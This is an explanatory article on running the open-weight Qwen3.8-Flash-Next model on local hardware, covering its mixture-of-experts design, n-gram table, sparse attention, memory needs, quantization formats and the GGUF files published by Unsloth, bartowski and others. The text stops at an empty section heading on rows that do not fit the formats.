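# Running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next locally: community quantization, hardware and reception

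## The model, its release and the tools for running it

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a language model from the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The team released it on August 26, 2026, as an early preview of the architecture of Qwen4, its next generation of models. The model takes in text, images and video and writes text, and anyone may download it. The original takes up about 360 GB, far more than an ordinary desktop computer's memory. On release day, the first compressed copy appeared, at about a fifth of that size, and people began running it on single machines of their own.

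The model is "open-weight", meaning that Qwen published its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it writes, as files. Anyone with the files can run the model on their own hardware, keep their text private, pay nothing per use, and compress or alter the model as they like. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through someone else's servers. Much of the coverage called the model "open source", which implies more than open weights. The Qwen Community License 1.0 allows copying and redistribution but requires some businesses to seek a separate agreement. Constantin (2026) writes in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* that the licence is the part of the release that matters under the EU's AI Act.

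### Tokens, parameters, experts and bits

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, according to Qwen's model card (the page that describes a published model), which Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF* reproduces. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 500 rounds, which is why local users quote speed in tokens per second. By default the model also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and those tokens take time too. It can handle 262,144 tokens at once, or up to a million with an adjustment to how it encodes their positions.

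A model's size is usually measured by its number of weights, also called parameters. Qwen advertises 125 billion, but SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* points out that this figure covers only the main model. The n-gram table, a lookup table indexed by the last two or three tokens, adds 51 billion, bringing the total to 176 billion. A small module for drafting several tokens ahead adds another 4 billion. Anyone who plans for a 125-billion-parameter model will underestimate the download by about 30 percent.

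The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 6 billion parameters to compute any one token. Each of its 48 layers contains 512 small sub-networks, called experts. For every token, a router scores these experts, and the layer uses the 10 with the highest scores plus one shared expert that works on every token. Going by Qwen's published dimensions, an expert of the usual kind consists of three matrices of 2,560 by 640 numbers, or roughly 4.9 million parameters. With 513 experts in each of 48 layers, the total is about 121 billion, nearly the whole main model. A single token uses 11 experts per layer, or about 2.6 billion parameters in all, and the rest of the 6 billion are in attention layers and other parts that every token uses. The computer still has to store all the experts, since the next token may need different ones, but it reads only a small share of them each time. The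 model therefore needs the storage of a large model but runs at closer to the speed of a small one, which suits a computer with plenty of fairly slow memory.

Quantization reduces the storage the model needs. Qwen's original weights are in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, so the model's 180 billion parameters take up 360 GB. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-NVFP4*, by lesj0610, lists the same size for the original. A quantized copy, or "quant", uses fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the quantizing program typically splits the weights into small blocks, stores a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest available value. At four bits, the file shrinks to a little over a quarter of its original size. The rounding makes nearly every weight slightly wrong, which shifts the probabilities the model gives to the next token. The size of that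 shift is the main thing to know before choosing a file.

Publishers put the level of compression in the file name. In Q4_K_M, for instance, the digit is the nominal number of bits per weight, and the letters identify the method and the size variant. The digit can mislead, because publishers keep some parts of the model at higher precision than others. Unsloth, the company whose versions drew most of the early attention, calls its smallest file, UD-IQ1_S, "1-bit", but at 72.5 GB for about 177 billion parameters, the file averages roughly 3.3 bits per weight.

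### What Qwen released

Besides the original weights, Qwen published an official version in FP8, an 8-bit format for servers. Alibaba also sells access to a hosted model called Qwen3.8-Flash, without the "Next". The technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技) reports in *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Flash，开源下一代Qwen4模型架构雏形* (2026) that Alibaba charges 1 yuan per million input tokens and 3 yuan per million output tokens, and that Alibaba puts the training cost almost 90 percent below that of its earlier Qwen3.7-Plus. According to the same report, the hosted model has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, so it is at least very closely related to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. For someone who doesn't need privacy or control, renting the hosted model is a very cheap alternative to buying local hardware.

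Qwen released the model to give developers time to prepare for the full Qwen4 family, as TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026) reported. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), which announced support in the serving program SGLang, compares it to Qwen3-Next, an earlier preview that introduced the architecture of Qwen3.5. Programs that ran Qwen3.5 needed changes to load the new files, because parts of the architecture are new. Three quarters of the layers use Gated DeltaNet, a method that condenses the preceding text into a summary of fixed size and that Qwen models have used since version 3.5. The remaining 12 layers use a new method, Qwen Sparse Attention, which selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens to consult. The n-gram table is also new, as is a wider connection between layers, which has four parallel streams where earlier models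 had one.

Qwen's model card compares the new model with several others. A selection of the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing real software) | 62.5 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing a whole code repository) | 48.1 | 42.3 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 55.7 | 33.4 | 41.3 | 36.6 |
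| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.7 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, many fields) | 35.9 | 30.8 | 33.8 | 40.0 |

These are strong results for a model with 6 billion active parameters, though it loses to Claude on Humanity's Last Exam and to DeepSeek's model on NL2Repo-Bench. The comparison with Qwen3.8-27B may matter more to local users, because that model takes far less storage, though it uses all 27 billion parameters for every token. The two are less than a point apart on SWE-bench Pro and 22 points apart on JobBench.

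The model's nine-point lead over Claude on SWE-bench Pro deserves less weight than it got, because it probably compares results on two versions of the test. Qwen corrected faulty tasks in the benchmark and reran the other models on the corrected version, but it used the officially published score for Claude, according to the notes in Unsloth's copy of the model card. 凤凰网科技 reported the lead without that qualification. It also placed the model close to Claude Opus 4.8, but Qwen's tables have no column for Opus 4.8.

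All of these scores are for the uncompressed model. In its guide to running the model at home, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Unsloth writes that the model outperforms Claude Opus 4.6 and can run on a device with 75 GB of memory. Both claims have some basis, though the model does not outperform Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam. But a device with 75 GB can hold only the most heavily compressed file, which Qwen did not test.

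### The software and the people who publish the files

Most of the files are on Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals publish models. ModelScope is its Chinese counterpart, run by Alibaba. Anyone with an account can download a model, compress it and upload the result under their own name, so a popular release soon has dozens of versions of uneven quality. Hugging Face limits each file to 50 GB, so the compressed copies of this model come in several parts, and the user has to download all of them.

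Most local users run ggml-org's *llama.cpp*, free software written in C and C++ that works on ordinary processors as well as graphics cards. Its file format, GGUF, stores the model's weights, vocabulary and the settings the program needs together. Easier-to-use applications such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on llama.cpp, and they can load a new architecture only after llama.cpp supports it and they have incorporated the change. Operators of data-centre hardware tend to use vLLM or SGLang instead, with formats such as FP8 or NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format.

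Unsloth makes open-source software for training and running models, including a desktop application, and publishes compressed versions of other developers' models. It calls its compression method Dynamic, now in version 3.0, and marks its files with the prefix "UD". In the guide, Unsloth thanks Qwen for "day zero access", meaning that Qwen let the company work with the model before the public release, which explains how a file could be ready at once. Unsloth also supplies much of the published data on how well the compressed versions retain the original's quality, and it publishes the files it measures.

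### Timeline

- August 25. Shortly after 11 p.m. Beijing time, a machine-written brief, DoNews' *阿里千问Qwen3.8-Flash-Next模型将于8月26日23时开源* (2026), announced that Qwen would post the model and an FP8 version on ModelScope at 23:00 the next day. RadixArk's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-NVFP4* (2026), a 4-bit version from the company behind SGLang, also bears the date August 25, but its card describes the files as a private candidate, and LMSYS counts them as a release-day publication.

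- August 26. TechNode gave the same hour, 23:00 in Beijing, which is 15:00 UTC. That was the plan. 凤凰网科技 reported the model as released and open-sourced in an article stamped 21:03, so the actual moment may have come earlier, or the reporter may have written from an embargoed announcement. SGLang supported the model the same day, after joint work with Qwen, NVIDIA and AMD. On the discussion site Hacker News, a commenter looking for Unsloth's files found only the 72.5 GB "1-bit" version, and others were still waiting for llama.cpp. By the end of the day a second file was available: Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, described trying both the 72.5 GB version and one of 78.9 GB on a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop computer.

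- August 27. The maintainers of llama.cpp merged support for the architecture into the main version of the program. The date comes from batiai's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*, the card of a Korean-language AI developer's own compressed versions, which identifies the change as pull request 27742. BatiAI had first written that support was still missing and corrected itself after an outside tester objected, which makes the date more credible.

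- August 28. BatiAI published its files. This follows from its remark that the merge had happened the day before.

Willison's post predates the merge by a day, so he presumably used a development version of the code. One commenter on Hacker News guessed that Unsloth had uploaded its first file mainly so that people could test the pending change. More files appeared soon after the merge. Unsloth now lists ten compressed versions between 72.5 and 188.2 GB. The volunteer bartowski, who publishes many GGUF files, offers 28 files from 70 GB up to the full 354 GB, according to a copy of the model card posted by Guile in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*. For readers who do not want to compare them all, bartowski recommends Q4_K_M, at 119.6 GB, and more generally a file one or two gigabytes smaller than the available memory. There are several other collections, including AtomicChat's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*.

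Support for the drafting module came later. This small added module, which uses what Qwen calls multi-token prediction, speeds up writing by proposing several tokens that the main model then checks together. Bartowski's card still has "no" under speculative decoding, the general name for this technique. The developer tarruda built a separate branch of llama.cpp, described in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next GGUF*, that supports drafting, includes changes for Apple's chips and can leave the n-gram table on disk. Unsloth then added drafting to its own application, though it gives no date, and told existing users to update and download the extra file. People who prefer plain llama.cpp have to build Unsloth's modified version, since the guide still directs them to the company's own pull request.

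## What the model keeps in memory and what it can leave on disk

To run Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a computer has to store the main weights, the n-gram table and a record of the text so far. For each token, the program reads gigabytes of the main weights, so they belong in memory. It reads only a few kilobytes of the n-gram table, which can stay on the computer's solid-state disk (SSD). The record of the text starts very small and grows with every token.

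Qwen publishes only the model's totals. The breakdown below comes from multiplying out the dimensions in Unsloth's copy of the model card, following the design in the Qwen team's technical report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026).

| Component | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token | Size in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 121.0 billion | 2.6 billion | 242 GB |
| Gated DeltaNet, 36 layers | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion | 4.2 GB |
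| Qwen Sparse Attention, 12 layers | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 1.2 GB |
| Four-stream connection between layers | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 1.3 GB |
| Vocabulary tables, input and output | 1.3 billion | 0.6 billion | 2.5 GB |
| N-gram table | 51.2 billion | 2,560 values | 102 GB |
| Drafting module | about 4 billion | only when drafting | 8 GB |

The first five rows make up the main model and total slightly more than the advertised 125 billion parameters, even without small parts such as the routers and the image encoder. About 6.5 billion parameters are active, or 6 billion without the output table, which Qwen probably doesn't count.

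### The main weights

The experts make up about 97 percent of the main model but well under half of its active parameters. For each token, the program uses about 2 percent of the expert weights and nearly all of the other weights.

This split helps people whose graphics card has too little memory for the whole model. They can put the parts that every token uses on the card and leave most of the experts in ordinary memory. A user on Qwen's Hugging Face page who tested the smallest Unsloth file reported that these shared parts take up about 3.9 GB. That fits the table above if they average roughly seven bits per weight, which is plausible because publishers usually compress them less than the experts.

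The experts are much harder to move to disk. For each token, the routers select 480 experts across the 48 layers, or about 2.4 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the program has to read 1.2 GB per token, not counting the shared experts, which are always needed and can stay in memory. A fast consumer SSD reads around 7 GB per second, which would limit the model to about six tokens per second even if the disk were always busy. The disk would sit idle some of the time, because each router depends on the output of the preceding layers, and the program cannot determine which experts layer 20 needs until layer 19 has finished.

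People have run a larger model's experts from disk, so AtomicChat goes a little too far in calling this "hopeless". InsiderLLM's *Your SSD Is the New GPU* (2026) describes a program by Dan Woods that ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a 209 GB file, on a MacBook with 48 GB of memory. The program kept 5.5 GB in memory and fetched experts from the SSD as needed, reaching 4.4 tokens per second. About 71 percent of the time, the expert it needed was already in memory because the operating system had kept it from an earlier read. At 4.4 tokens per second, a 5,000-token response would take 19 minutes, which is very slow for a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers.

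### How the n-gram table works

Every language model starts by turning each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it looks up in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The n-gram table does the same for sequences of n tokens, which in this model are pairs and triples. For example, if "New" and "York" are separate tokens, neither one's row in the ordinary table can hold much about the city, but a row for the pair can.

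A vocabulary of 248,320 tokens allows about 62 billion pairs and 15 quadrillion triples, too many for a table to give each its own row. The model instead uses hashing, in which a fixed formula turns the token numbers into a row number and many pairs or triples share each row. LMSYS describes 16 such formulas, eight for pairs and eight for triples. The model card gives the table 20 million entries. The sizes match if each formula has its own 20 million rows of 160 values, since 16 × 20 million × 160 is 51.2 billion.

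On those numbers, about 3,000 possible pairs map to each row, although most never occur in real text. Two pairs that share a row under one formula will rarely share one under the other seven, so the combination of rows still identifies a pair quite well.

For each token, the lookup runs as follows:

1. The program takes the current token and the two before it. A batch of new tokens does not include the earlier ones, so the program has to remember them for each conversation, as the developers of llama.cpp explain in the notes to a change in their code.
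2. The eight pair formulas turn the last two tokens into eight row numbers. The eight triple formulas turn the last three tokens into eight more.
3. The program fetches the 16 rows and joins them end to end. This gives 16 × 160 = 2,560 values, which is also the width of each of the model's four parallel streams.
4. At layer 2, learned matrices convert these numbers into four "keys", one for each stream, and a single "value" that all four streams share. The model compares each key with what its stream currently contains and computes a gate, a single number that scales the shared value for that stream.
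5. A short convolution mixes in the results from a few preceding positions, and the model adds the total to the streams. Layer 2 then continues as usual.

If R is the content of the streams, V the shared value and g the four gates, the update in steps 4 and 5 is:

U = g × V

R_new = R + U + SiLU(conv(norm(U)))

Here norm rescales the numbers, conv is the convolution and SiLU is a simple nonlinear function. The gate matters because the lookup depends on at most three tokens, which can mean different things in different texts, and the row may also contain traces of unrelated sequences. At layer 2 the streams already contain some information about the wider context, which the model can use to reduce the effect of a result that doesn't fit.

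### What the table adds to quality

The Qwen team tested the design on smaller models, changing one thing at a time. In one set of experiments, they moved a table of fixed size to different layers. Without the table, the test model had a loss of 1.585 (loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token) and averaged 45.4 percent on nine benchmarks. Adding the table at any layer they tried lowered the loss to between 1.540 and 1.544 and raised the average to between 46.6 and 47.9 percent.

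Placing the table at layer 2 gave the best average score, 47.9, but the scores showed no clear trend with depth: layer 25 reached 47.4, layer 1 reached 47.3 and layer 3 reached 46.8. Splitting the table between layers 2 and 25 gave 47.8. Differences this small could easily be noise, so the benchmarks are much clearer evidence for having a table than for putting it at any particular layer. The team chose layer 2 on practical grounds, because the computer can fetch the rows while it is still computing layer 1.

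Another set of experiments varied the table's size without changing the experts. The averages below are unweighted means of the nine benchmark scores that Qwen lists for this test. They are not comparable with the placement test's averages, which use a different selection of benchmarks.

| Table entries, as a multiple of the vocabulary | Loss | Average score | MATH | C-Eval (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
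| No table | 1.585 | 50.2 | 32.5 | 66.9 |
| 20× | 1.553 | 53.3 | 37.4 | 71.8 |
| 50× | 1.541 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 72.1 |
| 100× | 1.534 | 53.5 | 37.0 | 73.8 |
| 200× | 1.526 | 53.3 | 35.3 | 74.9 |

The loss keeps falling as the table grows, but the average benchmark score stops improving early. A table with 20 times as many entries as the vocabulary raises the average by about three points, and making it ten times larger adds nothing more. The Chinese benchmarks keep improving throughout, while the MATH score eventually drops. The released model's table has 20 million entries, about 80 times its vocabulary. If the team counted entries the same way in the experiments, this size is in the range where the average no longer improves. A much smaller table might have done nearly as well, at least for English.

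The Qwen team also tried replacing some experts with table entries while keeping the total number of parameters constant. The loss was lowest when the table held a quarter of the parameters, at 1.197 compared with 1.202 without a table, but the benchmarks showed no clear improvement. So there is no good evidence that a parameter in the table improves the model more than a parameter in an expert. The table's advantage is that its parameters need almost no computation and can be kept in cheaper storage. This helps someone who has 40 GB free on an SSD but no more room in memory, as long as their software doesn't have to load the whole file into memory.

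### Why the table can stay on an SSD

The table suits slow storage because the program reads very little of it and can identify the rows it needs in advance. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the program can compute all 16 as soon as it has the latest token, before layer 1 starts. It can't identify the experts it needs that early.

A common 8-bit format averages 8.5 bits per value because it also stores a scale for each small block. At that size, 2,560 values take up 2,720 bytes, which is the 2.7 KB per token that AtomicChat quotes. AtomicChat's recommended file stores the table at six bits, which lowers the figure to about 1.9 KB. AtomicChat measured 36 tokens per second on a MacBook with 64 GB of memory, and at that speed 2.7 KB per token comes to only about 0.1 MB per second.

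AtomicChat nevertheless puts the traffic at about 3 MB per second, some thirty times as much. It does not show its working, but the likely reason is that an operating system reads a file in whole pages. A page is 4 KB on most PCs and 16 KB on Apple's chips, and a row is only 170 bytes. The 16 rows lie scattered across the table, so each usually costs a full page:

- With 4 KB pages, 16 reads bring in about 66 KB per token, or 2.4 MB per second at 36 tokens per second.
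- With 16 KB pages, they bring in about 262 KB per token, or 9.4 MB per second.

The actual traffic should be lower than this, because the operating system keeps recently used pages in spare memory and common phrases recur. AtomicChat's 3 MB per second is about what a Mac would read if two thirds of the pages were already in memory. With or without this caching, the load is trivial for an SSD. Even at 66 KB per token, the table requires about 1/18,000 as much data as the experts do at four bits.

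The delay of each read could matter more than the amount of data. AtomicChat puts a single SSD read at under 100 microseconds. Fetching all 16 rows from disk one after another would therefore take up to 1.6 milliseconds, about 6 percent of the 28 milliseconds that each token takes at this speed. Fetching them together would take far less time. Reading a long prompt is more demanding. At AtomicChat's measured 518 tokens per second, the program needs about 8,300 rows every second, and reading them one at a time at 100 microseconds each would take up most of that second. Sleeping Robots' *EngramHalo.cpp* describes a modified version of llama.cpp that requests many rows at once for this reason, whereas the standard program waits for each row individually.

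Few people have directly measured how much keeping the table on disk slows the model. On a server with four NVIDIA H200 cards, LMSYS moved the table from the cards to main memory and fetched rows during layer 1. This freed about 25 GB on each card and changed throughput by less than 0.1 percent. The result is strong evidence that fetching rows ahead of time works, but main memory responds far faster than an SSD. Sleeping Robots reports that the developer of EngramHalo.cpp has published speeds of 39.3 tokens per second with the table in memory and 31.1 with it on an SSD. The two runs used different compressed versions of the model, and the in-memory run used the smaller one, so the difference can't be attributed to the disk alone.

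Most people who leave the table on disk use mmap, which makes a file look like part of memory but loads each page only when the program accesses it. This needs no special code for the table. But on a Mac, according to AtomicChat, llama.cpp gives the GPU all of any file part that contains GPU weights, so a table in the same part must also fit in memory. AtomicChat therefore puts the table in a separate part. The experimental version by tarruda stores it in a separate file.

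Leaving the table on disk saves the most memory relative to file size in the most compressed versions, because publishers shrink the experts more than the table. In Unsloth's 72.5 GB file, the table takes up 28.8 GB, or 40 percent, according to the same user on Qwen's page. With the table on disk, the remaining weights would need about 44 GB of memory. In AtomicChat's recommended 92.9 GB file, 38.4 GB stay on the SSD and 54.5 GB have to be in memory.

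### Gated DeltaNet: a summary of fixed size

The text itself also takes up memory. In ordinary attention, each layer stores a key and a value for every token, and compares each new token's "query" with all the stored keys to determine which values to use. (These keys and values are different from those in the n-gram lookup.) The store, called the KV cache, grows with the text, and so does the work of reading it.

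Three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next avoid this by using Gated DeltaNet. Instead of a growing list, each part of such a layer, called a head, keeps a single matrix S of 128 by 128 numbers, its "state". For every token it computes a key k, a value v and a query q, plus two numbers α and β between 0 and 1. It then updates the state in three steps and reads the result:

1. Fade the old state: S′ = αS.
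2. Look up what the faded state returns for the new key, and subtract that from the new value: e = v − S′ᵀk.
3. Write the difference back: S_new = S′ + βkeᵀ.
4. Read the output: y = S_newᵀq.

Because the head writes only the difference, a repeated key updates an existing entry instead of adding a new one. The state stays the same size whether the input is a ten-token question or an entire book. With 48 heads in each of 36 layers, it holds about 28 million numbers, which take up 57 MB at 16 bits each or 113 MB at 32 bits.

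A fixed amount of memory cannot preserve every detail of a long text, so the Qwen team keeps attention in one layer out of every four to retrieve exact passages. In a test of 25-billion-parameter models, this mixture averaged 53.8 percent on nine benchmarks, compared with 49.9 percent for a model with full attention in every layer. The benchmarks are mostly short questions, however, and the team stresses that the remaining attention layers are particularly important for long texts.

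### Qwen Sparse Attention: reading part of the record

The other 12 layers use Qwen Sparse Attention, or QSA. They store keys and values for every token, as usual, but consult only some of them. A small added component, the indexer, makes the selection:

1. It divides the text into blocks of four tokens and averages a short index key over each block.
2. For the current token, it computes four index queries and compares each with every block's key. A block's score is the sum of the four results, with negative ones counted as zero.
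3. It picks the 512 blocks with the highest scores, which contain 2,048 tokens, and adds up to three tokens from the last, incomplete block.
4. The layer then performs ordinary attention on those tokens, using their original keys and values.

For texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, this selects everything. Beyond that, quality depends on how well the indexer picks. The Qwen team first trained the indexer to imitate the full attention of the existing model, using about 2 billion tokens, and then trained the indexer and the model together on another 200 billion. On eight general benchmarks, the model averaged 76.8 percent with QSA and 75.9 percent with full attention.

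The team also ran MRCR, a test of finding specific passages in long texts. QSA raised the score from 30.7 to 40.5 at 512,000 tokens, but lowered it from 97.1 to 96.0 at 128,000 tokens and from 94.2 to 93.0 at 256,000. Few people with a home computer will go beyond the model's normal limit of 262,144 tokens, and within that limit QSA seems to lower the score by about a point.

### How large the KV cache gets

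The size of the KV cache follows from the model card. Each of the 12 QSA layers has 24 query heads, but they share only two sets of keys and values, each 256 numbers wide:

12 layers × 2 heads × 256 numbers × 2 (key and value) = 12,288 numbers per token

In BF16, which uses two bytes per number, the cache takes 24,576 bytes per token, or about 24 KB. A text of 131,072 tokens needs 3.2 GB, and the full 262,144 tokens need 6.4 GB. The indexer's keys add 768 bytes per token, about 3 percent. In another post on Qwen's Hugging Face page, a user calculates the same total from the model's configuration file. By that post's figures, Qwen3.8-27B needs more than two and a half times as much cache per token, although it is the smaller model.

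Some users credit QSA for the small cache. Sleeping Robots' *Running Qwen 3.8 Flash Next on Strix Halo*, an otherwise useful guide, says that QSA consults a fixed number of tokens, so the cache grows "sublinearly", or more slowly than the text. As evidence, it reports that going from 32,000 to 131,000 tokens took only about 3 GB more memory, compared with about 16 GB for a standard model.

The explanation is wrong because QSA limits only how much of the cache a layer reads for each token. The layer still has to store the whole cache, since the next token may need different blocks. LMSYS says this explicitly and attributes the saving to the arrangement of layers. The guide's own figures also don't show memory growing more slowly than the context. Between 32,768 and 131,072 tokens, a cache that grew in proportion to the text would need about 2.5 GB more in BF16, or about 1.4 GB more with the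 8-bit cache in the guide's configuration. The reported increase is larger than either, probably because llama.cpp's working buffers also grow with the context. The guide's estimate for doubling the context again, to 262,000 tokens, is about another 8 GB.

The cache is small because most layers don't keep one and the query heads share keys and values. If all 48 layers kept a cache, it would be four times as large. Giving each of the 24 query heads its own keys and values would multiply that by another twelve, to about 155 GB for 131,072 tokens. QSA makes the cache slightly larger by adding index keys. For planning, users can count 2.5 GB for every 100,000 tokens in BF16. llama.cpp reserves this memory at startup for the maximum length the user sets, even if the conversation stays short.

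What QSA does reduce is reading:

| Tokens in context | Stored in the cache | Read per new token with QSA | Read per new token with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.2 GB | 57 MB | 0.2 GB |
| 32,768 | 0.8 GB | 76 MB | 0.8 GB |
| 131,072 | 3.3 GB | 151 MB | 3.2 GB |
| 262,144 | 6.6 GB | 252 MB | 6.4 GB |

The amount of data read with QSA still rises with context length, because the indexer has to scan the key of every block before choosing which blocks to use. SemiAnalysis writes that the resources attention needs stop growing once the 2,048-token limit applies, but this is true only of the keys and values. At 262,144 tokens, the scan makes up four fifths of the data read. QSA still reduces the total 25-fold. Without it, attention at that length would read about twice as much data per token as the active weights take up at four bits.

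Local users do not automatically get this benefit. According to Sleeping Robots, the standard version of llama.cpp goes through the entire cache and masks out the tokens that QSA did not select. The answer is the same, but the program reads as much as it would with full attention. Once the text is longer than about 16,000 tokens, EngramHalo.cpp collects the selected tokens and reads only those.

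## How the weights are compressed to fewer bits

The publishers of GGUF files all start from Qwen's BF16 weights and choose from llama.cpp's number formats, but two files with the same label can differ in size by 30 GB. One reason is that publishers disagree about which parts of the model should get more bits. The other is that the model's dimensions prevent just over half of its weights from being stored in many of the formats, which is also why even the smallest files exceed 70 GB.

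### Rounding a block of weights

In Q4_0, one of the simplest four-bit formats, 32 weights share a scale, and each weight becomes a whole number q from −8 to 7. Unsloth gives the formula for recovering a weight in its article on Dynamic 3.0:

w = q × block scale

The simplified example below uses eight weights instead of 32. The largest is 0.70, so 0.10 is the smallest scale that lets the integers cover every weight in the block.

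| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.12 | −0.31 | 0.06 | 0.70 | −0.44 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Stored integer | 1 | −3 | 1 | 7 | −4 | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| Recovered weight | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Error | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.04 | 0 | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.03 |

The typical error (the root mean square) is 0.026. With two bits there are only four integers, −2 to 1, and the scale has to grow to 0.70 to reach the largest weight. Six of the eight weights then become zero, and the typical error rises to 0.19, about seven times as much. Real two-bit formats are more sophisticated, but they also have few values available.

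Small blocks limit the damage from unusually large weights. If the 0.70 in the example were 2.10, the scale would have to be 0.30, and each of the other seven weights would become −0.30, 0 or 0.30.

Q4_0 stores each block of 32 weights as 32 four-bit integers and one 16-bit scale, for a total of 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. Q8_0 uses eight-bit integers instead, which takes 8.5 bits per weight.

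### llama.cpp's formats

The documentation of ggmlR, a package for the programming language R, sorts the formats into families. Four of them matter here:

- Legacy formats, such as Q4_0, Q5_0 and Q8_0, use blocks of 32. Those ending in "_1" also store an offset for each block, so the available values don't have to centre on zero.
- K-quants, from Q2_K to Q6_K, use blocks of 256, which they divide into smaller groups. Each group has its own scale, but the format stores that scale in only a few bits. The saving pays for extras such as offsets. Q4_K, for example, has an offset for each group and still takes 4.5 bits per weight, the same as Q4_0.
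- I-quants, whose names begin with "IQ", go lowest. At the smallest sizes, they store one index into a fixed list of patterns for a whole group of weights. Nearly all of them use blocks of 256. IQ4_NL is the exception, with blocks of 32 and 16 unevenly spaced values that lie closer together near zero, where most weights are.
- MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 that share a power-of-two scale, and takes 4.25 bits per weight.

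Bartowski recommends I-quants below four bits on NVIDIA and AMD graphics cards, because they retain more quality for their size. On CPUs, they run more slowly than K-quants.

### The importance matrix

The best scale for a block may differ from the obvious one, because errors in some weights matter more than errors in others. Each weight multiplies an input value, called an activation. If that input is usually close to zero, an error in the weight barely changes the result.

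llama.cpp includes a program that measures this. According to llama.cpp's guide to the program, it runs the model on sample text and adds up the squared activations that reach each tensor (one of the matrices or tables that make up the model). The result is the importance matrix. When the quantizer then compresses a block, it looks for the scale s and integers q that minimise

weighted error = Σ aᵢ (wᵢ − s × qᵢ)²

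where aᵢ is the average squared activation for weight i.

In the example above, suppose a is 10 for the weight −0.44 and 1 for the others. With the scale of 0.10, the weighted error is 0.0198. A scale of 0.11 recovers −0.44 exactly and cuts the weighted error to 0.0091, even though the unweighted error rises from 0.0054 to 0.0091. The file stays the same size, and the user doesn't need the importance matrix to run the model.

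A mixture-of-experts model needs a lot of sample text, because each expert sees only the tokens that the router sends to it. With 10 of 512 experts at work, that is about 2 percent of the text on average. Publishers used very different amounts:

| Publisher | Text used | Average per expert | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtomicChat | 2.0 million tokens | 40,000 tokens | Agent tasks, code, reasoning, many languages |
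| bartowski | 0.3 million tokens | 5,800 tokens | 63 percent tool use and reasoning, the rest prose |
| BatiAI | probably 0.1 million tokens | 2,000 tokens | Korean, source code, English Wikipedia |

AtomicChat's corpus contains nearly 5 million tokens, but AtomicChat lists the run as 4,000 chunks of 512 tokens, which is about 2 million. BatiAI used 200 chunks, which would be about 100,000 tokens if its chunks were the same size.

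None of the three publishers compares files that differ only in the amount of sample text, so it is unclear how much the extra text helps. The sample text can also differ from what a publisher intends. BatiAI used to describe its sample text as a mixture of code, English, Korean and Chinese, then measured it and found it was 0.51 percent Korean. Its sample text for this model is 20 percent Korean by character count.

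### Different precision for different tensors

Publishers can also give each tensor its own format. According to Qwen's llama.cpp documentation, a good mixture of formats greatly reduces the quantization error while only slightly increasing the average number of bits per weight.

llama.cpp's standard labels are already mixtures of this kind. The final letters S, M and L stand for small, medium and large, and indicate how generous the mixture is, as the *GGUF quantization guide* explains. The rules are in llama.cpp's source code, in the file llama.cpp's *llama-quant.cpp*. The quantizer never compresses the routers. For Q4_K_M, it uses Q4_K for most other tensors but gives some of them Q6_K.

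Some of those upgrades go to the experts, which each have three matrices. The "gate" and "up" matrices each turn 2,560 numbers into 640, and the "down" matrix turns 640 back into 2,560. In a 48-layer model, Q4_K_M upgrades the down matrices in the first six layers, the last six, and every third layer in between, half the layers in total.

A publisher who wants a different mixture can override these rules tensor by tensor.

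### Unsloth's Dynamic 3.0

Unsloth's Dynamic method is mainly a way of choosing which format to use for each layer. Version 2.0 began adjusting the format of every possible layer, with a different combination for each model. Unsloth lists three changes in version 3.0: better sample text for the importance matrix, improved selection of layers, and "many more quantization techniques", which it does not name. The new sample text focuses on agentic coding, chat and multilingual use.

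Unsloth's Dynamic 3.0 rounds the existing weights without retraining the model to tolerate the rounding. Google did this kind of retraining for some versions of its Gemma 3 models. Retraining can recover quality, but it can also fit the model too closely to the training text.

Anyone can use Unsloth's importance matrix and look up the format of each tensor in the finished files. The article omits the rule for choosing those formats, so other publishers can copy a particular mixture but can't apply the method to a new model. Most of the article's detailed comparisons concern Qwen3.8-27B, which has neither experts nor an n-gram table. For that model, Unsloth kept the version 2.0 method for the larger files, where the new method brought little improvement.

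In November 2026 Unsloth announced version 3.1, which also covers Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The announcement gives benchmark results but doesn't explain what changed in the method.

### Rows that don't fit the formats

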